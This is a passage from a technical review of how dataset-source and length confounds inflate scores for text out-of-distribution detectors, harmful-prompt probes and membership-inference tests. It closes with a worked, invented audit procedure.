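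Capital letters are another possible cue. The frozen embeddings of uncased BERT, which lowercases its input, had an FPR95 of 0.61 on new sources, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, which keeps capitals. On new classes the two models were closer, at 0.75 for BERT and 0.71 for RoBERTa. But the large version of RoBERTa also keeps capitals, and it had an FPR95 of 0.59 on new sources, so other differences between the models must affect the scores.

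The frozen model's weakness on new classes depends partly on how the researcher extracts the embedding. When Chen, Yang and colleagues averaged the token vectors of the first and last layers instead of using the CLS vector, the Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 0.71 to 0.48 on new classes but rose from 0.30 to 0.36 on new sources. The frozen model therefore already contained some information about class that the CLS vector captured poorly.

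The proposed detector, GNOME, puts the frozen and fine-tuned Mahalanobis scores on a common scale and averages them. Its FPR95 was about 0.37 on new sources and 0.36 on new classes. It had the best average of all the methods tested, though it was not the best on either type of shift alone.

### Larger language models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* extends the comparison to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The table gives Mahalanobis AUROCs for the paper's far-OOD and near-OOD tests. Each far-OOD test is named after its ID set, and the near-OOD tests split the banking or travel requests in CLINC150 by intent.

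| Model | SST-2, far | 20 Newsgroups, far | Banking, near | Travel, near |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B, frozen | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 13B, frozen | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| 30B, frozen | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| 65B, frozen | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.958 | 0.980 |

All the AUROCs on the far tests were between 0.991 and 1.000, so those tests hardly distinguish the models. On the near tests, the 65B model was clearly better than the other frozen models. Its FPR95 on banking requests was 0.255, compared with 0.568 for the 7B model.

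Fine-tuning improved the 7B model on the near tests and did no real harm on the far ones, so the trade-off found with RoBERTa isn't inevitable. The training method seems to matter. These results came from training LLaMA to write out the label's name as ordinary text. With a classification layer instead, as is usual with RoBERTa, the distance scores again got worse with training.

The size of the drop from far to near also depends on the model. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.995 on 20 Newsgroups to 0.958 on the banking test for the fine-tuned 7B LLaMA, and from 0.983 to 0.821 for a fine-tuned large RoBERTa. The banking test removed the same surface differences for both models, so RoBERTa's drop of 0.16 can't be a fixed effect of removing shortcuts. RoBERTa often mistook questions about bills for questions about a bank balance. LLaMA made this mistake less often, though it still failed on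 the most similar wordings.

Scores can also be very high when both sets come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues tested their likelihood ratio on three sets of requests to digital assistants. With Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.994 on ROSTD, 0.993 on SNIPS and 0.917 on CLINC150. For SNIPS, they treated requests about the weather and restaurant bookings as OOD and the other five intents as ID. These OOD requests have distinctive subjects and vocabulary, so a high score is unsurprising.

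On the same three datasets, raw likelihood had AUROCs of 0.960, 0.912 and 0.821, without the reversals that length differences had caused on the 20 Newsgroups pairs. The results also depended on whether the method used ID labels. A Mahalanobis detector trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.982 on CLINC150, compared with 0.917 for the likelihood ratio, but did slightly worse than the ratio on SNIPS. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels, since CLINC150 has 150 familiar intents and their SNIPS test had five.

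### Results with matched lengths

Saghir also removed differences in length within six datasets. Saghir embedded each text by averaging the token vectors from the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, and used the cosine distance to the ten nearest ID texts as the anomaly score. The detector used no class labels. All AUROCs below come from texts matched on word count.

| Dataset | OOD texts | Texts per side | AUROC |
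|---|---|---:|---:|
| ROSTD | Requests outside the known intents | 275 | 0.921 |
| AG News | Sports news, with world news as ID | 442 | 0.904 |
| SNIPS | Two search intents, with five other intents as ID | 406 | 0.806 |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope requests | 314 | 0.668 |
| News Category | All but the five most frequent classes | 449 | 0.638 |
| Banking77 | 27 of 77 banking intents | 444 | 0.573 |

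After matching, word count barely separates the two sets in any of these datasets, yet the AUROCs range from near chance to above 0.9. This range plausibly reflects how much the two sets differ in topic. World news and sports news have largely different vocabularies. The Banking77 split assigns intents by label number, which puts closely related questions in different sets. In the usual alphabetical numbering, questions about a pending transfer are in-distribution, but questions about how long a transfer takes are out-of-distribution.

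The rows differ in more than topic, though. ROSTD extends an existing dataset with OOD requests that were collected separately, so some differences in source may remain. The familiar sets also differ in breadth. On AG News, the detector only had to learn what world news looks like. On CLINC150, it had at most 500 reference texts for 150 intents, or about three per intent, so even a familiar request could be far from its nearest neighbours. Chen, Yang and colleagues used 15,000 training requests, and their frozen RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.828 on CLINC150 without length matching.

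The two studies got similar results on News Category. Both used the five most frequent classes as the ID set, and the frozen models had AUROCs of 0.638 with length matching and 0.659 without it. Average lengths were almost equal before matching, so there was little length difference to remove.

The results for AG News are much further apart, at 0.904 and 0.693, but the splits were different. Saghir used one familiar class and one unfamiliar class, while Chen, Yang and colleagues used four familiar classes and put all the remaining ones in the OOD set. The models also differed, so the gap of 0.21 doesn't isolate the effect of the split. It does show that knowing a test is "same-source" is little help in judging how difficult it is.

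Likelihood scores can do badly even when the topics are far apart. In another comparison on AG News, with slightly different samples, Saghir found an AUROC of 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.539 for perplexity. Qwen3-0.6B was not trained on the ID texts, and there is little reason to expect sports news to be less predictable than world news for a general language model. Qwen3-0.6B is also small. The LLaMA results suggest that larger models would do better on close topics, but Saghir ran this comparison on only one model.

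20 Newsgroups becomes a difficult benchmark when the OOD texts also come from it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, removed one newsgroup at a time from the training data, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest and tested whether detectors flagged the missing group. For the group about Mac hardware, every detector fitted only to ID texts had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. The dataset has a separate group for PC hardware, which probably explains much of the difficulty. A linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples had an AUROC of 0.882, so the features contained information about the difference that the detectors did not use.

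### When a low score comes from a faulty split

A same-source score can also be low because the researcher made a mistake. While testing a detector on scanned documents, Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326 with memos as the OOD class. The model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set still contained them. The detector correctly ranked memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. Nearest-neighbour distance improved from 0.634 to 0.924.

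This mistake is specific to splits by class, since nobody would accidentally leave film reviews in a reference set of newsgroup posts. Balachandran proposes treating it as a warning sign when a supervised classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly but no detector fitted to ID data has an AUROC above 0.65. In tests with image models, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean splits. It would not flag the Mac hardware result, because the supervised AUROC of 0.882 is too low.

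### Lost shortcuts or closer topics?

With nearest-neighbour distance, the frozen RoBERTa model's score falls by 0.184, from 1.000 on 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 to 0.816 on News Category split by class. This drop cannot be attributed to shortcuts alone, because the two sets in the News Category split are also closer in topic.

Even in an ideal case, there may be no single correct way to divide the drop. Suppose that surface features and topic are independent, and that each separates the ID and OOD averages by a certain number of standard deviations, $d_{\text{surface}}$ and $d_{\text{topic}}$. If all the distributions are normal with equal spread, a score that combines both kinds of evidence in the best way has

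$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{surface}}^2+d_{\text{topic}}^2}{2}}\right)$$

Let the surface difference be 4 for different sources and 0 for the same source, and let the topic difference be 1.5 for distant topics and 0.5 for close ones. These are invented values, and they give the following AUROCs:

| | Distant topics | Close topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different sources | 0.999 | 0.998 |
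| Same source | 0.856 | 0.638 |

AUROC drops by 0.36 in total, from 0.999 to 0.638. Removing the surface difference first lowers it by 0.14, and then moving the topics closer lowers it by another 0.22. In the reverse order, moving the topics closer lowers it by only 0.001, and removing the surface difference lowers it by 0.36. Lost shortcuts therefore account for either 40% of the drop or nearly all of it, depending on the order. The order matters because AUROC can't exceed 1, so either kind of evidence can keep the score high when the other is removed.

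The results of Uppaal and colleagues roughly fill three of these four cells with one frozen model. Changing both source and topic gave an AUROC of 0.988 or more. Changing the source but not the subject (IMDB reviews against SST-2 sentences) gave 0.967 and 0.996. Changing the topic within one source gave 0.816 and 0.550. So changing the source was enough for a very high score, but changing the topic within News Category was not. However, news about sport is much closer to news about politics than a film review is to a post about motorcycles, so these results don't show how the model would handle a large change of topic within one source. Saghir's 0.904 on AG News suggests a frozen model can do fairly well on such a test.

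The choice of classes can also matter within a single source. On News Category, frozen RoBERTa with nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.816 when Uppaal and colleagues kept similar classes on the same side of the split, and 0.659 when Chen, Yang and colleagues split the classes by frequency. Closer topics across the frequency split would explain the lower score, but Mahalanobis distance did no better when similar classes were kept together (0.550, against 0.575 with the frequency split). The studies also differed in sampling, layer and number of neighbours, any of which could have contributed.

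A better test would vary the distance between topics and keep everything else the same, and two recent papers have suitable designs. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) uses a language model to select the held-out classes, prompting it either for classes similar to the familiar ones or for the most dissimilar. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which describes software for building text classifiers, sorts OOD texts into four grades. "Close" texts belong to unfamiliar classes in the same broad category as the familiar ones, "mid" texts belong to other categories in the same dataset, "far" texts come from another dataset, and "very far" texts are gibberish. Comparing close with mid mostly shows the effect of topic, while going from mid to far also changes the source. The test set contains equal numbers of texts from each available grade, so a single AUROC for the whole set would blend the two effects.

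To measure the effect of source as well, a researcher needs two sources that cover the same topics. If the ID set is political news from HuffPost, an OOD set of HuffPost sports news changes only the topic, one of political news from another publisher changes only the source, and one of that publisher's sports news changes both. The *kFolden* benchmarks contain some of what this design needs, including a pair of different sources with the same subject areas. The topics also have to match in content, not just in name. If one publisher's "politics" is mostly elections and another's is mostly foreign affairs, the source-only comparison also changes the topic.

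## Do tests built from language-model prompts and training data have the same flaw?

Source and subject also change together in tests outside the standard OOD pairs. Tests of harmful-prompt detection often take harmless prompts from one dataset and harmful prompts from another. Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text often compare older texts with newer ones. Word-count audits separate the two groups well in many of these tests, and almost perfectly in some. Researchers in both fields have also tested whether more sophisticated methods depend on the same kinds of cue.

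### Word counts and harmful prompts

One way to recognise harmful requests with little compute is to train a probe on the internal state of the language model that receives them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on seven datasets of harmful prompts: AdvBench, ForbiddenQuestions, BeaverTailsEval, JailbreakBench, StrongReject, MaliciousInstruct and HarmBench. The harmless prompts came from two datasets of instructions for an assistant, Alpaca and Dolly, and two of factual questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. The researchers took at most 500 prompts from each dataset, paired one harmless dataset with one harmful one, and kept 20% of the prompts for testing. The probes used the model's state at the last token of the prompt, and their accuracy was consistently above 98%.

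For comparison, the researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers on single words and on sequences of two or three words. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word or sequence $w_j$, which occurs $c_j(x)$ times in prompt $x$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}+\sum_j c_j(x)\,\ln\frac{P(w_j\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w_j\mid\text{harmless})}$$

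If "summarise" makes up 0.2% of the words in the harmless dataset and 0.01% in the harmful one, each occurrence divides the odds that a prompt is harmful by 20. Accuracy with single words and word pairs ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95.

The low end of that range is less impressive than it looks because MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts. If it is paired with 500 Alpaca prompts, a classifier that labels everything harmless would be 83% accurate. Some of the predictive words probably also name the harm, and a detector should respond to those. The naive Bayes result therefore gives reason for caution about the datasets, but it doesn't show what the probes learned.

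Testing the probes on new datasets is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, then applied them to one new harmless dataset and two new harmful ones. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
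| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Each new dataset contains only one kind of prompt, so a probe that labelled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions came close to those scores. Larger models were not reliably better, and probes on the first or middle layer failed in much the same way as those on the last layer. The new prompts were not inherently hard to classify, since three of the models were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench when asked directly whether a prompt was safe.

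Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making "a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. Unlike the inference models in Srikanth and Rudinger's similar experiment, the probes usually didn't change their answer when an edit changed the correct one.

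A second rewrite kept the harmless meaning but changed the phrasing, and the probes then flagged at most 17%. The researchers concluded that the probes rely on how harmful datasets phrase instructions. That is probably right, though the first rewrite can produce odd English, and the second may have introduced a new cue. An OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca instructions used as harmless training examples, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because they resembled Alpaca.

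Individual words also affected the results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest that contain alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

### Different origins in a jailbreak dataset

Matching prompts on length does not solve this problem. Saghir notes that the benign and jailbreak prompts in the Jailbreak collection have different origins, a difference that remains when their lengths are equal. The trajectory radius had an AUROC of 0.850 on Jailbreak after matching, one of the better results in Saghir's length-matching experiment, but that score could reflect either the jailbreak attempts themselves or the sources of the prompts.

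On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the matched AUROC was 0.657, but only 18 prompts on each side remained after matching, and the result could be due to chance. The same score had matched AUROCs of 0.623 on JailbreakBench and 0.500 on JailbreakHub. These collections differ in several ways, so the lower AUROCs don't show how much of the 0.850 came from the source.

Saghir also found that JailbreakClassification, meant as an additional test set, was the same dataset under another name. Hundreds of its texts had internal features identical to those of texts in the development data. Its AUROC of 0.811 would have looked like a successful replication, so Saghir left it out of the summary of results on other collections.

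### Unsafe prompts as out-of-distribution texts

The probes trained on harmful examples, which rewards learning any cue that separates the two datasets. *Trust The Typical* introduces T3, which works like an ordinary OOD detector. It fits a model of safe prompts, using no harmful examples, and flags prompts that depart from it.

The main ID set, or "safe mixture", contains about 40,000 safe prompts. The main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as the sources, and an appendix adds hh-rlhf, a set of chatbot conversations in which annotators chose the better of two responses. The table shows results for the version of T3 that uses a one-class SVM.

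| ID set | OOD set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safe mixture | Six sets of toxic comments, posts and web text | 0.963–0.994 | 0.02–0.19 |
| Safe mixture | Policy violations in five fields (PolyGuard) | 0.962–0.998 | 0.00–0.15 |
| Safe mixture | AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.17 |
| Safe mixture | WildGuardMix, two splits | 0.885–0.888 | 0.28–0.37 |
| Safe mixture | JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.45 |
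| Safe mixture | HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.59 |
| Safe mixture | MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.68 |
| Safe mixture | BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.88 |
| Safe mixture | XSTest | 0.580 | 0.88 |
| OpenAssistant | Toxic prompts in 14 languages (RTP-LX) | 0.977–0.982 | not given |
| Dolly | 46 jailbreak prompts (HILL) | 0.978 | 0.04 |
| OR-Bench, safe prompts | OR-Bench, toxic prompts | 0.934 | 0.25 |
| hh-rlhf, chosen responses | hh-rlhf, rejected responses | about 0.5 | not given |

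(The paper's definition of "FPR@95" corresponds to FAR95, but the printed values fit FPR95. On OR-Bench, 0.2517 is 151 of the 600 toxic prompts and doesn't correspond to any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.)

Ganguly and colleagues report no length matching, word-count baseline or test with formatting removed, so we can't tell from the paper how easily surface features separate these pairs. Many of the pairs combine different kinds of writing. The safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while the toxic sets include tweets and comments on news articles.

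Some evidence counts against a simple shortcut. With the same six toxic sets, nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs of only 0.77 to 0.84 and Mahalanobis distance 0.62 to 0.73, so the difference in source did not automatically produce a near-perfect score. In a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, however, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944. The OR-Bench result is more persuasive because both sides come from one benchmark, and its safe prompts are ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. An AUROC of 0.934 there suggests that T3 can detect more than a change of dataset, although the two sides may still differ in length or wording.

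The hh-rlhf result suggests the opposite but is hard to interpret. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the chosen responses contain a lot of profanity and that the chosen and rejected responses may differ by a single word. The label also records which response an annotator preferred, so a rejected response need not be harmful.

T3's features give another reason to pay attention to the source. For each prompt, T3 computes four statistics in each of three embedding spaces. Precision and density compare the prompt with neighbourhoods of safe prompts. Recall and coverage also use the other prompts in the test set. If $B_k(y;Y)$ is the ball around prompt $y$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in test set $Y$, recall is the share of the $m$ safe reference prompts that fall inside it:

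$$\mathrm{Recall}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[x_i\in B_k(y;Y)\right]$$

Suppose a tweet's nearest safe prompt is 0.5 away. If the test set consists of tweets and the $k$-th nearest test text is 0.3 away, the ball contains no safe prompts and recall is 0. If the test set were more varied, the $k$-th nearest text might be 0.8 away, and the same tweet would have a recall above 0. Texts can therefore look more anomalous when the whole test set comes from one source, whether or not they are harmful.

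In an ablation on toxicity and safety benchmarks, precision and density alone gave AUROCs of 0.949 to 0.967 and FPR95s of 0.21 to 0.35. Adding recall and coverage reduced the FPR95 to 0.02 or less. T3 can therefore get a high AUROC without using the other test prompts, but its very low error rates depend on them.

A direct test would be to run T3 on harmless texts from the same sources as the toxic ones. Several of the toxicity datasets contain such texts. If T3 flagged ordinary news comments as often as toxic ones, it would be detecting news comments rather than toxicity. Saghir made a similar comparison with a different detector, the trajectory radius. With non-toxic comments from Civil Comments as the ID set and toxic ones as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.496 before length matching and 0.467 after it. T3 had an AUROC of 0.968 on toxic comments from the same collection, but with assistant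 prompts as the ID set. The detectors are too different for the gap to measure the effect of source, but only Saghir's test requires a detector to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

The multilingual results need a similar comparison. Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's safe reference texts as English, so a harmful German prompt differs from them in language as well as content. T3 doesn't need the difference in language to score well, since it did equally well on the English prompts in RTP-LX. But only a test on harmless German prompts can show whether T3 would accept them.

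### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use it to check whether a model was trained on copyrighted books, leaked private data or test questions. Methods for doing this, called attacks, typically use the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to their training texts.

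Testing an attack requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Developers of large models often keep their training data secret, so researchers have collected members from sources the model was probably trained on and non-members from texts that appeared after its training ended. The non-members are therefore newer than the members.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) and independent work by Meeus and colleagues tested whether text alone was enough to separate members from non-members. Their classifiers never query the model, so they can't detect any trace of training and can succeed only if the texts themselves differ between the two sets.

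Das and colleagues used three such rules. The first extracts the dates in a text and classifies the text as a member if none is later than a cut-off. The second is a bag-of-words classifier. The third finds words or short sequences that are much more common among members, and classifies a text as a member if it contains any of them. In the table, TPR is the share of members that a method identifies when it wrongly classifies 1% or 5% of non-members as members.

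| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Text-only rule | What gave the sets away |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Years, such as 2014 and 2023 |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Contractions, such as "didn't" |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Word choice, no examples given |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Word choice, no examples given |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in citations |
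| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | Topical terms, such as "pre-registered" |
| LAION-MI image captions | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | Non-English letters and special spaces |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | Links ending in ".htm" or ".html" |

The text-only rules did better on all eight datasets, but on three of them by less than one percentage point. Das and colleagues rebuilt some of the datasets, including the Gutenberg one, because the originals were not public, so those comparisons are approximate.

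Meeus and colleagues identified the contractions in BookMIA. Their bag-of-words classifier had AUROCs of about 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, compared with 0.74 and 0.88 for the attacks reported in the paper that introduced both datasets. The gap was much smaller on full arXiv papers, with 0.69 for word counts and 0.68 for the attack. On a set of paper abstracts, which rarely contain dates, word counts still reached 0.60, partly because words such as "training" and "github" had become more common.

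Researchers had already tried to remove the difference from several of these datasets. The member and non-member Gutenberg books all first appeared between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers had put the non-members online later, when the site used a different template. Cutting the first and last 10% of each book removed most of the template text, but Meeus and colleagues' classifier still had an AUROC of 0.889. The non-members contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer offensive terms.

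LAION-MI uses foreign captions translated into English as non-members, and includes only captions that a classifier could not easily label as members or non-members. A few unusual characters still revealed which captions were members. One was the non-breaking space, which the translation software could not produce. It occurred in 0.3% of members and practically no non-members.

Even papers from consecutive months differed in their text. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker from a computer-vision conference's template. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the conference deadline fell in the same month.

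As with OOD detectors, a text-only rule's success doesn't prove that an attack used the same cues. But Meeus and colleagues also tested attacks on members and non-members from a random split of a single collection, the Pile. Eleven attack scores had AUROCs between 0.468 and 0.539 across six kinds of text, and word counts also performed close to chance. Many of these attacks looked effective on the older datasets, so differences between the texts probably explain much of their earlier success.

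The attacks can be useful. In an earlier project, Meeus and some of the same colleagues inserted unique artificial passages into a model's training data and kept similar passages out. When a passage occurred 1,000 times in training, the best attack had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.543 for word counts, so the attack could detect something that was not in the text itself.

### What carries over to OOD detection

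In membership inference, a difference between the two sets of texts is an accident of collection. An ideal test draws members and non-members from the same distribution:

$$p(x\mid\text{member})=p(x\mid\text{non-member})$$

Das and colleagues recommend random splits because no rule that sees only the text can then do better than chance, so any audit result reliably above 0.5 means the test is faulty. A random split can't serve as the benchmark for OOD detection, because the ID and OOD distributions must differ for there to be anything to detect.

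In membership inference, an AUROC of 0.99 for word counts therefore shows that the sets are unsuitable. In an OOD test, the same score may reflect a new topic, as it probably does for DBPedia split by class, and someone has to look at the words to find out. Harmful-prompt detection has the same ambiguity, because harmful and harmless prompts are supposed to differ in content but not in dataset style.

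Comparing a method with the baseline is also less informative in OOD detection than in membership inference. A membership attack that clearly beats the best possible text-only rule must be using information from the model, because the rule has no access to it. An OOD detector and a word counter both judge the text itself, so a detector that does better may be better at recognising the subject or may be using a surface cue that word counts miss. Meeus and colleagues warn that in membership inference, a near-perfect baseline leaves an attack little room to do better, which could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a model has memorised nothing.

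The kinds of shortcuts that reveal which dataset a text came from do carry over. Matching the Gutenberg books on publication year left the website template in place, just as matching prompts on length leaves their source unchanged. Splitting texts at random can also let a classifier learn individual authors' habits. When Das and colleagues kept each BookMIA author on one side of the training-test split, the AUROC of their word-count classifier fell from 0.914 to 0.803. A word-count audit of forum posts or reviews could produce too high an AUROC for the same reason.

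LAION-MI also shows why an average measure can miss a cue. A yes-or-no rule that catches 8.9% of members and 1% of non-members has an AUROC of only

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.089-0.01}{2}\approx 0.54$$

The rule identifies more than three times as many members as the best attack at the same false positive rate, but an audit that reported only this AUROC would make the sets look almost inseparable. Similarly, a leftover tag or signature in a small share of the texts in an OOD test could have little effect on AUROC but account for most of the detections at a strict threshold.

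## How should a dataset pair be audited before its scores are reported?

Researchers noticed the years in WikiMIA and the contractions in BookMIA only after other papers had published scores on those datasets. The checks that exposed these shortcuts are simple enough to run on an OOD test before publication, and a full audit can be done in a day. Detector scores can also be quick to compute; Saghir ran the comparison detectors for the length-matching experiment in about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

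An invented dataset pair, with made-up numbers, illustrates each step. The ID set contains posts from a home-repair forum, and the OOD set contains questions from a gardening site. The detector scores each text by its nearest-neighbour distance to a reference set of 4,000 other repair posts, using embeddings from a frozen language model.

### Prepare the texts and fix the rules

The researcher first decides which parts of each post count as text. In the example, every gardening question ends with a "Tags:" line, and many repair posts quote earlier messages. One script removes the tag lines and quoted messages from all the texts, including the reference posts, and truncates each to 256 tokens. The researcher then refits the detector on the cleaned reference posts.

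The next step is to remove exact and near duplicates within each set, between the two sets, and between the test and reference posts. This leaves 1,000 of 1,090 repair posts and 1,000 of 1,045 gardening questions. The same rule should apply to both sets, and it should not be too strict, because a strict filter can leave only unusual texts, as it did with the GitHub code. Meeus and colleagues therefore suggest using the word-count audit to choose how strictly to filter. Such filtering may explain why *Leak It* (2026) found a word-count AUROC of 0.646 on a benchmark that began as a random split.

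The researcher writes down the score's direction, the number of neighbours, the embedding layer and the result that would count as success before computing any detector scores. The direction is easy to get wrong. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that perplexity ranked AI-written text in the wrong direction, and that reversing the score gave an AUROC of about 0.91. A researcher who discovers such an error on the test texts needs new texts to show that the reversed score works.

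Saghir's test on ironic tweets is a good example to follow. Saghir decided in advance that nearest-neighbour distance had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 and beat the trajectory radius by at least 0.10. Its AUROC was 0.415, and Saghir reported the failure without trying another score.

### Run the baselines and measure overlap

The next step is to train four supervised classifiers. The first uses only word count, the second uses only formatting (such as capitals, digits and line breaks per 100 characters), and the third uses both. The fourth uses the count of each word divided by text length.

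With five-fold cross-validation, every text gets a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. The researcher divides the texts into five parts, trains a classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every part has been scored. All texts by the same author go in the same part.

The one-class baselines use only the reference posts. They measure distance from the average log-length, Mahalanobis distance on the formatting counts, and nearest-neighbour distance on TF-IDF vectors. The TF-IDF baseline uses the same reference posts and scoring rule as the detector, so any difference between their results comes from how they represent the text.

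Two overlap measures then describe the pair as a whole. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares word frequencies, and maximum mean discrepancy compares embeddings from a model unrelated to the detector. In the example, the values are 0.24 and 0.31, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for two random halves of the repair posts. A high divergence with a low discrepancy would suggest that the datasets use different words for similar content. Here both are high, so the datasets clearly differ, but neither measure shows why.

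### Compare texts that look alike

Matching on length alone would leave the formatting differences in place. The researcher can match on both at once by using the classifier that combines them. If $f(x)$ stands for a text's length and formatting, and $e(x)$ for the true probability that a text with those features is OOD, then

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid f(x),\ e(x)=c)=c$$

The classifier estimates, from length and formatting, the probability that a text came from one dataset rather than the other. If two texts have the same true probability, their length and formatting give no further information about which dataset each came from. Because the classifier's probabilities are only estimates, the researcher sorts the texts into bands by estimated probability and checks how well the classifier still separates the datasets within each band.

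| Estimated probability of OOD | ID texts | OOD texts | AUROC, length and formatting | AUROC, TF-IDF | AUROC, detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–0.2 | 620 | 40 | 0.64 | not used | not used |
| 0.2–0.4 | 140 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 110 | 110 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 80 | 170 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.8–1 | 50 | 620 | 0.62 | not used | not used |

Length and formatting still help distinguish ID from OOD texts in the two outer bands, since a text at 0.01 and one at 0.19 fall in the same band. The researcher drops those bands and draws equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from the other three. This leaves 250 of each, only 25% of the texts.

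The matching does not use the bag-of-words classifier's output, because that would remove questions full of words like "seedling" and "compost", which a detector of unfamiliar subjects should recognise.

### Results and verdict

The researcher can compute the confidence intervals with Saghir's bootstrap. In each of 1,000 rounds, the researcher draws ID and OOD texts at random with replacement, repeats the matching and computes every score on the same texts. The middle 95% of a score's results form its interval. If some authors wrote several texts, the researcher should instead draw authors at random and include all the texts by each author drawn.

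| Score | Raw AUROC, 1,000 per side | Matched AUROC, 250 per side | 95% interval, matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length, supervised | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.47–0.57 |
| Formatting, supervised | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.44–0.54 |
| Length and formatting, supervised | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Bag of words, supervised | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Length, one-class | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.55 |
| Formatting, one-class | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47–0.57 |
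| TF-IDF, one-class | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Detector | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.83–0.89 |

The raw AUROC of 0.96 is poor evidence that the detector recognises gardening as an unfamiliar subject, because length and formatting alone reach 0.91. The matched result is better evidence, because the detector still has an AUROC of 0.86 where length and formatting are close to useless. That is 0.11 higher than the TF-IDF baseline (interval for the difference 0.07 to 0.15). The researcher can claim that the detector uses something other than the measured length and formatting cues, and that it does better than word frequencies under the same conditions. Both claims cover only texts that could plausibly have come from either site.

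A paper using this pair should publish the whole table, the counts in each band, the cleaning and duplicate rules, and the share of texts kept. It should also report the baselines that did badly, because a reader who sees only the bag-of-words result can't tell whether length contributed.

Repeating the random splits is also worthwhile. Janga and Zhan set a threshold that should have flagged 5% of 200-token human passages, but on one split Binoculars flagged 6.83%, with an interval of 5.38% to 8.53%. Over 300 random splits, it flagged 4.95% on average. The single-split interval did not account for chance variation in the texts used to set the threshold.

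### Why subtracting the baseline doesn't work

It is tempting to subtract 0.91 from 0.96 and conclude that the detector adds 0.05. But two very different detectors could have the same raw AUROC of 0.96. One might ignore length and formatting entirely, in which case removing those cues would leave its AUROC unchanged. Another might make full use of them. If surface and topic evidence are independent and all scores are normally distributed, its AUROC from topic alone would be

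$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1.75^2-1.34^2}\right)=0.87$$

where 1.75 and 1.34 are the points below which 96% and 91% of a standard normal distribution lie. Subtraction gives 0.05 for both detectors. With a baseline of 0.95, it would give 0.01 for both, although their AUROCs from topic alone would be 0.96 and 0.73.

It is sounder to compare the detector with a one-class baseline on the same matched texts, because the shared cue is nearly useless to both and their scores are further from the ceiling of 1. The gap between the scores still depends on which texts remain after matching, so it only compares the two methods on those texts and does not measure "semantic ability".

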